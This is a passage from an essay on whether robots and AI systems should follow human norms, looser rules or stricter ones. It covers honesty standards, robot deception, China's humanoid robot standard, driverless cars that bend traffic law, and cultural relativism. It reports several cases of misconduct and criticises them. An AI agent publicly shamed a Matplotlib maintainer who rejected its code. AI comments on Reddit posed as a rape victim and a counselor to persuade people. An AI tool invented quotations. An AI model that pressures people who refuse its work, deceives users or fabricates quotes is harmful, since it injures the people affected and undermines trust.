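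Robots can also break norms for lighter reasons. *Oh F**k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?*, which also raises the concern that norms can be outdated or paternalistic, describes three studies of a robot that makes a small mistake, such as knocking over a cup, and then stays silent, says something mild such as "Oops", or swears. In an online study of 76 students, participants found the swearing robot the funniest and felt closest to it. In a broader sample of 98 US adults, participants didn't find the swearing robot significantly funnier than the mild one or feel significantly closer to it, and swearing made the robot less likable and caused more discomfort. When 52 people met the robot on a campus, their reactions to swearing and to "Oops" didn't differ significantly.

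In both online studies, the video with a religious curse got the worst reactions. Tastes also varied, and one participant on campus disliked the robot's swearing despite being "a swearer". The researchers suggest adapting such robots to their users. A robot that has no information about its listeners can say "Oops" and get most of the benefit of swearing.

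## Separate rules for machines: honesty, disclosure and consent

Instead of having a machine copy a human norm, a deployer can give it a looser or stricter rule. The deployer can also add a rule that has no equivalent for people. These departures need different justifications.

A looser rule lets a machine do what people in the same setting may not. One reason for such an exemption is that a breach does less damage when a machine commits it. A colleague who pointed out every typo in everyone's emails would soon be unpopular, because the corrections can look like showing off. People accept the same corrections from a spell checker because it has no standing in the office to improve. Another reason is that the machine's task matters more than the damage, as when a robot goes ahead of a queue to deliver urgent medication.

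It is reasonable to hold machines to stricter rules than people where a machine can do more damage by the same act, or where the usual sanctions don't restrain it. A visitor may look around someone's living room and remember what he sees, but a robot vacuum with a camera can record the room in detail and send the recording to the manufacturer, so it makes sense to limit what it stores. Stricter rules are also easier to justify if the machine can comply with little effort.

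A chatbot or an automated voice on the phone can pass for a person, so its deployer has a reason to make it disclose that it is a machine. People who meet don't need a similar rule, because nobody would mistake them for anything but human.

### White lies

Most people would tell a friend that a bad haircut looks good, and many would think it rude not to. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) argue that AI systems should meet a higher standard. They wrote when GPT-3 was a leading language model, so the persuasive systems that worried them were mostly hypothetical then, but such systems now exist.

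Their standard concerns truthfulness rather than honesty. For every statement S:

- An honest system states S only if it believes S.
- A truthful system states S only if S is true.

Evans and colleagues prefer a rule of truthfulness to one of honesty because it is hard to establish what an AI system believes, if it believes anything. A rule of honesty could also backfire, because a system rewarded in training both for making a false statement and for being honest might come to believe the statement. Since no system is always right, they would prohibit "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that a contemporary AI system could have recognized as such. The prohibition would apply whatever the system's motive, even a kind one, but the system would nearly always be allowed to stay silent.

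One premise of their argument is that an AI system can lie to millions of people and tailor the lie to each of them, which a person can't easily do. It can also lie only to people who know little about a subject and tell experts the truth, so that nobody who could expose the lie hears it.

Evans and colleagues also think the usual sanctions would work poorly on AI systems. Many laws against lying require an intention to deceive, which is hard to show for an AI system. Social disapproval restrains people who care about their reputation. A company that uses software to lie to customers doesn't have to worry about whistleblowers, as it would if it wanted its staff to lie. The deployer can still face sanctions, but may be hard to identify or may plausibly claim the lie was an accident.

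The other main premise is that high standards would have fewer drawbacks for machines than for people. Scientists and lawyers who speak in court need long training to avoid falsehoods, and still make mistakes. AI systems may eventually do better, and developers might build some that can't lie even when their deployer tells them to. Compliance would also be easier to check. A company could record everything its chatbot says and have other software assess it, whereas doing this to people would require constant surveillance. Finally, people need some freedom to lie to protect their privacy, and this freedom seems less important for machines.

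The argument is strongest against lies that serve the speaker, such as when a sales chatbot tells each customer whatever will make her buy. Scale less clearly makes white lies worse, since each of a million flattered people gets a small pleasure. The better reason to forbid white lies is that flattery makes praise worthless. Someone who doubts one friend's opinion of her essay can ask another friend, but if millions of people get feedback from the same few models, and those models always give praise, it may be hard to find an independent opinion.

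Evans and colleagues accept that some falsehoods are beneficial. Fiction is easy to accommodate because the system can say first that it is telling a story. Such a warning would ruin a white lie, which only works if the listener believes it. For such cases, they suggest that systems could refuse to comment, people could develop norms against asking certain questions, and regulators could allow a few closely supervised exceptions, such as undercover police work under a court order.

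Refusing to comment on haircuts would spare people's feelings only if the system refused every time, because praising only the good ones would reveal what it thought of the rest. A true, kind remark is often better, for example that short hair will be easy to look after. This would satisfy the narrow rule against falsehoods, but Evans and colleagues also hope for systems that don't use true statements to mislead, so the remark shouldn't leave the person thinking that the haircut looks great.

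### Polite untruths that people expect

In Iran, a taxi driver may tell a passenger the ride is free. The passenger is supposed to insist on paying, and the driver then names the fare. In many other places, hungry guests turn down the first offer of food, and exhausted hosts say dinner was no trouble. Someone who skips these polite falsehoods may seem cold or rude. A worldwide ban on AI falsehoods could therefore impose the manners of blunter cultures on everyone else, a form of the norm bias that Coggins and Steinert warn about.

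This objection is fairly easy to answer for fixed formulas. The driver's offer deceives nobody who knows the custom, so it is no more a lie than a line in a play. Evans and colleagues allow false sentences in a story if the system has made clear that it is telling one, and a shared custom can make it equally clear that an offer isn't meant literally. A driverless taxi in Tehran could make the polite offer to local passengers, but a tourist who doesn't know the custom might accept it and leave without paying.

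The objection is harder to answer when a polite untruth works only if the listener believes it. In some families, in China and elsewhere, relatives hide a terminal diagnosis from an elderly patient and expect doctors to cooperate. Suppose a suspicious patient asks a chatbot what her medication is for. The chatbot could refer her to her doctor, but that would protect the secret only if everyone who asked got the same reply, and then the chatbot would be useless to patients who want to know. If it answers truthfully, the family can no longer follow its custom.

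A truthful answer still seems right, because she asked a direct question about her own body and may make important decisions based on the reply. Here the stricter rule for machines overrides a local norm, and the family has a real complaint. The chatbot can break the news more gently by asking how much she wants to know before it explains.

Allowing for customs also makes the standard harder to apply. Evans and colleagues want to judge what a system said, not the effects of saying it, partly because effects are much harder to trace. It is easy to check whether a taxi ride is free, but harder to find out whether the passenger understood the offer as a polite formula. A company or government could also defend a convenient falsehood as a local custom. A deployer might do best to allow only a short list of formulas that nearly everyone in the place recognizes, and to drop them when the listener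 seems to be an outsider.

### Which lies people accept from a robot

Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, asked people directly about robots that deceive. They recruited participants online and analyzed answers from 498 of them. Each read one of three stories:

- Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease, asks her care robot when her husband will be home. He died about three years ago. The robot says he will be home soon.
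- A cleaning robot in a rented vacation home secretly films a guest.
- A robot that works in a store helps a colleague carry a couch. It can't feel anything, but it complains that it will be sore the next day. The colleague tells it to stop and asks another worker to help her.

| The robot's deception | Average approval (−100 to +100) | Average deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Share who called it deceptive |
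|---|---|---|---|
| Lying to Maria | +22.7 | 62.4 | 55% |
| Pretending to get sore | −39.3 | 60.4 | 55% |
| Filming in secret | −74.6 | 78.3 | 73% |

Participants found the lie to Maria about as deceptive as the pretended soreness, but their approval of the lie was 62 points higher. Their approval therefore depended on more than how deceptive they found the robot. Most of those who read about Maria justified the lie, usually by saying that it prevented harm or spared her feelings. Participants were much less willing to accept a robot that misled people about itself, whether it claimed a feeling it lacked or hid an ability it had.

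*Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (Brewer Gillham, 2024), an article about the study, overstates this contrast. It reports that most participants considered the secret filming unjustifiable and that about half thought the same of the pretended soreness. In the paper, 58 of 161 participants (36 percent) considered the filming unjustifiable, compared with 38 of 166 (23 percent) for the pretended soreness and 10 of 169 (6 percent) for the lie to Maria.

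Of the 161 participants who read the story about the robot filming, 111 said that the owner or manager of the house had engaged in deception too. In the other two stories, about three-quarters thought that only the robot had deceived anyone. These results fit the view that deployers are responsible for what their machines do, at least when the deployer's gain is easy to see.

The stories differ in too many ways to show that people judge a robot's lie by its subject. Secret filming invades a guest's privacy as well as hiding a capability, and the robot in the store caused extra work for someone. Maria's robot lied to her for her own benefit, when she could no longer remember the truth, so her story doesn't show that people want robots to flatter healthy adults. Opinions about Maria's robot also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 59.4 points. Rosero acknowledges that written stories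 give only a baseline, and expects more insight from studies in which people interact with robots.

Even so, the results count against an absolute ban on AI falsehoods. Evans and colleagues mention psychiatry, where a falsehood may protect someone with impaired judgment, and suggest that a system allowed to lie should at least be truthful about when it may do so. Maria's family could agree in advance to what the robot will tell her. But the robot may not need to lie. It could say her husband isn't home at the moment and ask how they met.

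The results also suggest a limit on white lies. A chatbot that says "I love your haircut" makes a claim about its own feelings as well as about the hair. Saying that the haircut is tidy, if it is, would avoid misleading the person about either.

### China's planned standard for humanoid robots

On December 2, 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) proposed nine mandatory national standards for humanoid robots, one of them on ethical design. MIIT's notice, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), invites comments from December 3 to 9 on the plan to draw up the standards. This is an earlier stage than the "draft rules" described in The Straits Times' *China plans rules to stop people falling for robots* (2026).

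Writing for the state news agency Xinhua, 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, describe what the ethics standard would require. A humanoid robot would have to:

- keep indicating that it is a robot for as long as it is switched on
- get the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact
- have a one-touch control that turns off its emotional mode
- limit "excessive emotional companionship" and not lead users into emotional dependence
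- carry a unique identifier that nobody can alter

*China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the standard would apply to robots that work closely with people in home care, elderly care, childcare and public services. The identifier is meant to let investigators trace an incident to whoever is responsible. Evans and colleagues point out that sanctions fail when nobody knows who deployed a machine, and the identifier would help with this problem.

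Two days earlier, the Ministry of Science and Technology had issued separate guidelines for robot research and development. According to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026), the guidelines call for easily recognizable markers on robots and say that robots must not hide that they are non-human or imitate people in ways that could cause confusion.

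The requirement that robots identify themselves as robots is a clear example of a rule specific to machines. People decide what to reveal, whom to trust and how much sympathy to feel partly based on whether they are dealing with a person. In the story about the couch, the colleague's concern would have made sense if the robot could get sore. A deployer knows that its robot is a machine and can usually disclose this with almost no effort.

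But a marker alone wouldn't have prevented her mistake, because she already knew that her colleague was a robot and still worried about it when it complained. The rules about emotion address this problem more directly than the rule about identity. They are also consistent with the survey in which Americans often resisted care and romance from an AI. An off switch for emotional behavior has no human equivalent, since patients can't switch off a nurse's cheerfulness.

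How a robot identifies itself should still depend on the setting. A spoken reminder every few minutes would disturb readers in a library and worshippers in a temple. It might also frighten someone like Maria, who could react each time as if learning for the first time that her companion is a machine. A label or a colored light would be enough in most places, though a blind user would need something audible.

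The consent rule is a stricter version of a human norm. People also need consent before they touch each other intimately, but they often give it without words. A patient who holds out an arm to a nurse has agreed to an injection, and friends who lean in for a kiss on the cheek have agreed to the kiss. Local norms determine which gestures count as consent. A robot can misread such gestures, so it is reasonable to require a clearer signal from its user.

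How often a care robot has to ask for confirmation will depend on what counts as intimate. If the term covers lifting a patient out of the bath, the robot may have to ask several times a day. A patient who has just fainted can't confirm anything, and one with advanced dementia may agree without understanding the question. Human carers rely on emergency rules in these situations, or on relatives or guardians who can decide for the patient, and the standard will need something similar.

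The word "excessive" leaves even more room for interpretation. Stan reports that the robot makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft the standard. These companies know what is technically possible, but they also have a commercial interest in robots that people grow attached to.

### An experiment on Reddit

A national standard sets the same minimum everywhere. Online communities often make their own rules for bots, which can differ between forums or projects.

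On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum has more than 3.8 million members, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. Its rules prohibit bots and AI-generated comments unless they are disclosed. University of Zurich researchers nevertheless posted more than 1,700 AI-generated comments there without disclosing them. The software developer Simon Willison notes that the experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025 and used dozens of accounts.

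AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces the forum moderators' announcement telling members what had happened. In some comments the AI posed as a rape victim, in others as a trauma counselor or as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. One language model inferred each target's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political views from earlier posts, and another used these to tailor the argument. A small research team was able to produce something very close to the personalized persuasion that Evans and colleagues predicted.

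The researchers told the moderators about the study only afterwards. They said they had checked every comment for harm, and that disclosing the AI would have made the study impossible. They apologized for breaking the forum's rules but considered the subject important enough to justify breaking them. The moderators replied that they would have refused permission. They also pointed out that OpenAI had studied AI persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on anyone who hadn't agreed.

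The university issued the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter scrutiny, including coordination with communities before such studies. But Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the research. It considered the risks minimal and the results too valuable to suppress.

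A human member who invented a rape to win an argument would also have broken the ordinary norm of honesty. The machine-specific rule matters for the remaining comments, in which the AI argued sensibly without inventing a biography. A person could have posted those freely, but members still had a reason to object to an AI posting them, because they had come to exchange views with people and had adopted a rule to protect this. Minimal harm is a weak defense on Valentini's view, since the family that borrowed the barbecue harmed nobody either.

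The researchers are right that an archive of old posts can't show whether a live AI changes people's minds, and that people who know they are talking to an AI may respond differently. But they exempted themselves from a rule that existed to protect others. They could have looked for a community willing to be told that some comments over the next few months might come from an AI. The notice would have affected the results somewhat, but members could have decided whether to stay.

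### An agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library maintained by volunteers. The change addressed a task labeled "Good first issue", and the volunteer Scott Shambaugh closed the request (Willison, 2026). The agent then posted a link to a blog article it had written accusing him of prejudice. In the article, it attributed the refusal to insecurity and wrote that Shambaugh "tried to protect his little fiefdom" (quoted in Cyber Magazine, 2026).

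In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that Matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code because reviewing submissions takes up volunteers' time. The project also reserves some easy tasks for newcomers so they can learn how it works. Shambaugh had spent longer describing one such task and measuring the possible gain in speed than he would have needed to make the change himself. That effort would have been wasted on an agent that wasn't going to become a regular contributor.

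A commenter on his post objected that he should have judged the code, not who submitted it. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth adding. But the task was partly meant to teach beginners, and even good code from anyone else would have defeated that purpose. An experienced programmer who took beginners' tasks would cause the same problem, so the rule against AI submissions extends a norm that already made sense among people.

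The agent's reaction was more serious than its original mistake of breaking the project's rule. By publicly shaming Shambaugh, it tried to enforce a rule the project had never adopted, that projects must not turn away code because an AI wrote it. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had read its article and not his account. Ars Technica then covered the dispute using quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to Shambaugh. These were negligent falsehoods in Evans and colleagues' sense, and apparently nobody intended them.

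It is unclear how much of this a person directed. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that defines an agent's personality in a "soul" document that the agent can edit. Shambaugh thinks someone may have ordered the attack, or the agent may have arrived at it from instructions to be resourceful and have opinions. The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator later apologized to Shambaugh, Cyber Magazine reports.

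Either way, the operator was responsible for the attack, having either ordered it or left the agent unsupervised. But for a while nobody could hold the operator to account, and even the apology had few consequences for someone anonymous. Other projects might shun a human programmer who published such an article under her own name, but the agent could start again under a new one. This is only one incident, but it supports the claim that ordinary social sanctions restrain AI agents poorly.

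Shambaugh could apply the project's rule quickly because the agent's website identified it as an AI. On r/changemyview, the moderators couldn't apply theirs until the researchers wrote to them. Other rules for machines are also hard to enforce if nobody knows which participants are machines. Unfortunately, deployers have a reason to hide that an agent is an AI, because its work may be refused if it says so, but will be considered if it poses as a person.

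If machines that pose as people can't be reliably detected, Evans and colleagues suggest certifying trustworthy AI systems, so that an uncertified system can't pass as a certified one. This would help people decide which AI systems to believe. It would help less on a forum meant only for humans. Such a forum would need members to prove that they are human, which would make them less anonymous.

Communities like these have a strong claim to set their own rules for bots, because an agent that enters is a guest. Before it posts, its deployer should check the rules on AI and, if there are none, ask the maintainers or moderators. But a community's rules can exclude more people than it intends. Someone with dyslexia may rely on a language model to write clearly, and a complete ban on AI text could shut her out. The two rules here are more careful than that, since she could use AI on r/changemyview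 if she disclosed it, and matplotlib's general policy requires a human in the loop but doesn't ban code written with AI.

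## When common practice departs from the law: driverless cars

The moderators of r/changemyview and the maintainers of Matplotlib mean their rules for bots literally, but drivers follow traffic law only roughly and don't expect much more of each other. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, quotes Cossette Drossler, who runs an accounting firm in San Francisco: "I do California rolling stops. I grew up in San Francisco." A rolling stop means slowing down at a stop sign without quite stopping, which she says she does only when it's safe.

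A driverless car that obeys every rule may surprise the drivers around it, such as someone behind who assumes that it will roll through a stop sign as they would. If it copies those drivers, it breaks the law by design. A person who rolls through a stop sign makes that choice at one intersection and risks a ticket, whereas a company has to make the choice in advance for every car it runs and write it into the software.

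### Tesla's rolling stop

On October 20, 2020, Tesla released software that did roughly what Drossler does. It was part of Full Self-Driving (Beta), a driver-assistance system that only a limited group of customers could use at the time. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with the US road safety regulator, sets out seven conditions for a "rolling stop":

- The function was switched on in the car's settings.
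- The car was approaching an all-way stop, where traffic from every direction has to stop.
- It was traveling below 5.6 miles (9 kilometers) per hour.
- It detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there either.
- It had sufficient visibility.
- Every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less.

If all seven conditions held, the car went through without stopping first. Otherwise it came to a complete stop.

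Tesla met the regulator on January 10 and 19, 2022, to discuss the function, and the next day it decided to recall 53,822 cars through a software update that disabled rolling stops. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality* says the company acted "proactively", but that overstates its initiative, since the decision followed two meetings with the regulator. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries, but it acknowledged in the filing that entering an all-way stop without stopping may increase the risk of a collision. Doing so also violates most state laws, as Motor Authority points out.

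Predictability is a weak argument for this function, because the car rolled through only when it had detected nobody nearby who could have expected it to do anything. (A driver close behind might be an exception, if the software didn't count that car as relevant.) The main benefit was saving the people in the car a second or two. A full stop gives a driver time to notice someone she has missed, whereas the conditions about cars and pedestrians work only if the system has missed nobody. In Tesla's favor, a car that checks these conditions every time may well be more careful than many of the people who roll through.

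Rolling stops are also probably not a social norm in Bicchieri's sense. Most drivers tolerate them, but few would say that a driver *ought* to roll through, so a car that stops completely usually violates nobody's expectations. Some neighborhoods may be exceptions. Drossler doesn't want to be behind a Waymo that stops completely on a quiet street with no one around, but she doesn't entirely trust the cars to judge the risk of rolling through either.

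A year later, Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with the system. Fortune (2023) reports that the regulator's examples again included cars that didn't stop completely, as well as cars that went straight from a turn-only lane. The system also didn't always follow speed limits.

### Waymo's more assertive cars

The cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, were very cautious at first. If a Waymo reached a stop sign at the same time as another driver, it would wait, and it readily let others in. By 2025 the cars were less cautious. According to SFist (2025), they had begun to creep forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian was nearly across, as most drivers do even though it is technically illegal. Bindley describes a Waymo at a four-way stop that set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. In San Bruno, two police officers saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn and pulled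 it over. A Waymo employee apologized through the car's speaker, and the officers couldn't issue a ticket because California law didn't yet let them cite a car without a driver.

Some of these may have been mistakes, but the general change was deliberate. Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, told Bindley that the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive". He said that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic, and that Waymo couldn't have expanded with them in a city as busy as San Francisco. His colleague David Margines argues that assertive cars are more predictable because they do what people expect of other drivers. But Waymo hasn't adopted every local habit. One resident had heard of a Waymo rolling through a stop sign, and the company replied that it designs its cars to stop completely.

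Ludwick also points out that traffic rules can conflict. Drivers shouldn't cross a double yellow line, but they shouldn't obstruct traffic either, and a car stuck behind a stopped delivery truck has to break one of these rules. Human drivers go around the truck, and Waymos now do the same. This seems right, because other drivers expect it, the law is unclear, and waiting can hold up a whole street. One passenger stopped taking Waymos downtown after hers spent several minutes behind a double-parked car.

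Copying human drivers is a much worse idea at a crosswalk. A Waymo startled Marc Schreiber, who was crossing in front of it, when it started to accelerate as soon as he had passed its front end. A driver waiting behind the car might have expected it to move, but Schreiber expected it to stay put, and he is the one who would get hurt. The local norm therefore includes what pedestrians expect as well as what most drivers do.

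Margines's argument also assumes that people expect a Waymo to drive like a human, but San Franciscans had spent years learning that it didn't. Schreiber, who preferred the strict version, immediately concluded that somebody had changed the programming. Another driver was amazed to see two Waymos change lanes in a tunnel where she had never seen anyone do so. The cars are easy to recognize, so a consistently cautious Waymo might have been at least as predictable as an assertive one, although it would still have held up traffic.

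Margines says the company's data show that the change made its cars safer, but SFist hadn't seen the data. Waymo's overall record is good. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that, by the company's figures, its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries or worse. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found crash rates lower than human drivers' by 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). But none of these figures isolates the effect of assertive driving. Wilkins, in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, objects that making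 the cars more humanlike undermines the safety case for having them. Waymo's record shows no sign of that so far, but a more cautious fleet might have had even fewer crashes.

Consideration for other drivers can also override the law by accident. Waymo had designed its cars not to get in the way of buses, including school buses. But the law requires drivers to stay stopped for a school bus while its red lights flash or its stop arm is out, since children may be crossing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that after Waymo changed how its software predicts other road users' intentions in August 2025, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it might be blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way. Nobody was hit, but Waymo knew of 12 citations.

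Waymo updated its software to prioritize staying stopped, but the update may not have been enough. In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 Waymo cars after more of them passed stopped school buses. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations came after the update.

### Cones, gestures and stopped traffic

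On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. Three Waymos had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. Waymo says nobody was hurt. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the DMV was mainly worried about "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working. It will keep the restriction until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem.

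The patrol cars were running a traffic break, in which officers slow traffic and hold it behind them while someone clears a hazard. According to Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, the Waymo came up to a line of stopped cars, edged toward an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. An officer swerved into the gap, and the Waymo eventually went back to waiting with the other cars.

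The other drivers apparently didn't need a sign to know they should stay back, because they could see patrol cars in front of a row of stationary traffic. The airport robot made a similar mistake when it failed to recognize the line at the café. Staying behind the patrol cars is a matter of law as well as manners, because the officers have legal authority to stop traffic, even without a sign or a traffic light. So even a car whose designers care only about the law has to understand informal signals.

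Hand signals cause similar trouble. Waymo issued a second recall in November 2026 over intersections where officers direct traffic by hand. In one case, a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view, and a collision followed. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. A human driver told to wait will normally keep waiting when a truck passes in front of the officer, because she knows the instruction still applies. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) adds that police sometimes need drivers to ignore the posted rules and follow an officer instead. A car that always put the traffic light first would then be breaking the law.

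The construction zones are weaker evidence about informal signals, since cones and closure signs are official markings. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers six events in Phoenix in April, in which Waymos drove past ramp closure signs, and seven Waymos that drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on one day in May. Waymo says the software failed to recognize the construction zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The company updated the software in June, but there were eight more cases between October 1 and November 6. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, and Rivers report that Waymo released another update on November 6, and that three cars drove into lanes closed off with cones three days later. The recall covers all 4,488 cars, and for now the remedy is to keep them off freeways.

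Other drivers' behavior could have helped here too. If everyone on a busy freeway avoids an open-looking lane, that lane is probably closed. A driverless car therefore needs information about what drivers around it usually do, even if its designers never want it to imitate them.

### Copying practice, obeying the law or changing it

The case for copying common practice is mostly the argument from predictability, applied to traffic. Where drivers usually depart from the law, a car that obeys it surprises them or holds them up, so it should drive as they do unless that is dangerous in itself. But obeying the law doesn't always surprise or delay people. A car that waits behind a delivery truck holds people up, while one that stops at an empty intersection hardly affects anyone. People on the same street can also expect different things, as the drivers and pedestrians at the crosswalk did. And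 human drivers use some judgment about when to bend a rule that a machine copying their average behavior might not reproduce.

The argument for obeying the law is about who gets to decide:

1. Traffic law applies equally to drivers, pedestrians and visitors, and voters can hold the people who make it to account.
2. A company that programs its cars to break the law puts its own judgment in place of theirs, and it profits from faster trips.
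3. Obeying takes little effort for a machine, which doesn't get impatient or run late.
4. So a driverless car should obey the law.

This argument is stronger for machines than for people, since one decision affects thousands of cars. Bryan Reimer of MIT, who studies automated vehicles, also thinks people expect robots to do better than humans. The main difficulty is that two laws sometimes conflict, so the car has to break one of them. What other drivers do is then a sensible guide to which one, but this doesn't mean the company may ignore any rule it finds inconvenient.

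The third option is to change the law to permit what people already do safely. Tesla's seven conditions could almost serve as a first draft. Legislators would have to hear from pedestrians and cyclists as well as the company, and would decide in public whether saving a second or two is worth the risk. But this is slow, and US traffic laws vary by state. It's also unclear whether the change should apply to everyone or only to machines. If everyone could legally roll through stop signs, people would do so without checking seven conditions. If the law exempted only machines, a robotaxi could legally do what the driver behind it would get a ticket for, and some drivers would probably copy it anyway.

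In April 2026, the California DMV announced new regulations for autonomous vehicles and emphasized safety requirements, oversight and enforcement (California DMV, 2026). Such rules make it easier to hold companies to traffic law, but they don't settle whether a particular traffic law is sensible.

The three approaches agree about some norms of the road and disagree about others:

| Practice | Copy practice | Obey the law | Change the law |
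|---|---|---|---|
| Letting another driver merge | Keep | Keep, since the law usually allows it | No change needed |
| Following an officer's gestures | Keep | Keep | No change needed |
| Crossing a double line to pass a stopped truck | Keep | Unclear, because rules conflict | Add an explicit exception |
| Rolling through an empty all-way stop | Keep, but with little benefit to others | Drop | Possible, under strict conditions |
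| Creeping forward before a pedestrian has crossed | Keep only if drivers' expectations are all that counts | Drop | Hard to justify |
| Driving slightly over the limit with the traffic | Keep | Drop | Raise the limit where the road is safe enough |

Obeying the law seems the best default, with exceptions for officers' instructions and real conflicts between rules. A company that thinks another rule is pointless can ask legislators to change it, just as the Zurich researchers could have asked the moderators before they posted. Until the rule changes, the company's cars should stop at the empty intersection.

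Speeding is the hardest case, because a car that keeps to the limit while everyone else drives much faster may be a hazard. Staying in the slow lane would often solve this. Where it doesn't, the company can keep its cars off that road, as Waymo is now doing with freeways for other reasons.

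## Disputed norms: dress and gender rules for robots

A company can ask legislators to change a traffic rule it finds pointless, but dress and gender rules are often harder to change because they rest on custom and religion as well as law. The people they burden most may also have little say in them. Many are contested norms, meaning that a substantial part of the people they bind reject them or want them changed. These rules raise the question of whether a deployer should dress a robot that looks like a woman as women in that place have to dress.

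Asking local people how they feel works reasonably well for a temple, but it helps less with dress and gender rules, because people will disagree and some of those who object may not dare to say so. The deployer also needs some way to decide which norms deserve to be followed at all.

### The relativist argument

The Greek historian Herodotus tells how the Persian king Darius asked some Greeks what payment would persuade them to eat their dead fathers, as a people called the Callatiae did. They said nothing would. Darius then asked some Callatiae whether they would burn their dead fathers, as the Greeks did, and they were horrified. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* retells the story as an early example of relativistic thinking. Moral relativism holds that moral judgments are true or false only relative to some standpoint, such as a culture's, and that no standpoint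 is superior to all others.

Applied to a robot in Saudi Arabia, the argument would go like this:

1. Conduct is right or wrong only by the standards of some society, and no society's standards are better than another's.
2. A robot in Riyadh acts in Saudi society.
3. So only Saudi standards determine how its deployer ought to dress it and make it behave.

Cultural differences alone don't establish the first premise. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people have also disagreed about how human beings came to exist, yet there is a correct account. Relativists can reply that nobody has proved a moral code the way scientists prove a factual claim. But that lack of proof is equally compatible with there being no moral truths at all, relative or otherwise.

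The standard objection to relying on local norms is that the existence of a norm doesn't show that it is right. If local standards determined what is right, slavery would have been right in a slave society, and sexist practices would be right in a sexist one. A company asked to supply robots for catching runaway slaves would have had no moral reason to refuse. Anyone in that society who campaigned against slavery would also have been wrong by definition.

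Relativists can answer that a society's deeper standards may condemn what most of its members do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) mentions the suggestion that Americans gave up slavery partly by accepting the implications of values they already held. This answer makes relativism more plausible but much less useful to a deployer, who would have to work out what those deeper standards imply instead of copying what people do.

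Another version says that standards have authority because people have agreed to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers an agreement made when a few people held great power over the others. Accepting it may have been prudent for the weaker side, but it is hard to see why that should bind them morally. Dress rules that men made for women are an obvious case.

The step from the second premise to the conclusion is weak too. People belong to a nation, a religion, a profession and a family, and these may have different standards for the same woman. It is also unclear why a foreign company should adopt its hosts' standards. Some relativists think people should judge by their own standards, and others think they should use those of the person they are judging. Neither view implies that a Hong Kong company should use Saudi standards for its own decisions in Riyadh.

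Most philosophers deny that relativism requires tolerance, though people are often drawn to it because they think it does. A society's own standards may require it to impose its customs on its neighbors, and a relativist who said that every society ought to be tolerant would be proposing a universal rule. Tolerance can still be a good moral principle, but like any other it has limits.

The philosopher David Wong, who calls himself a relativist, thinks that more than one morality can be adequate, but that any adequate morality must promote both cooperation and individual flourishing. For a deployer, this roughly means that many local norms are acceptable and some are not.

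### A framework for companies abroad

Managers working abroad faced this problem long before robots worked in public. In *Values in Tension* (1996), the business ethicist Thomas Donaldson asked whether such managers should follow local norms or apply their home standards everywhere, and he argued for a position in between. He and Thomas Dunfee, also a business ethicist, developed this position in *Ties That Bind* (1999) as "integrative social contracts theory".

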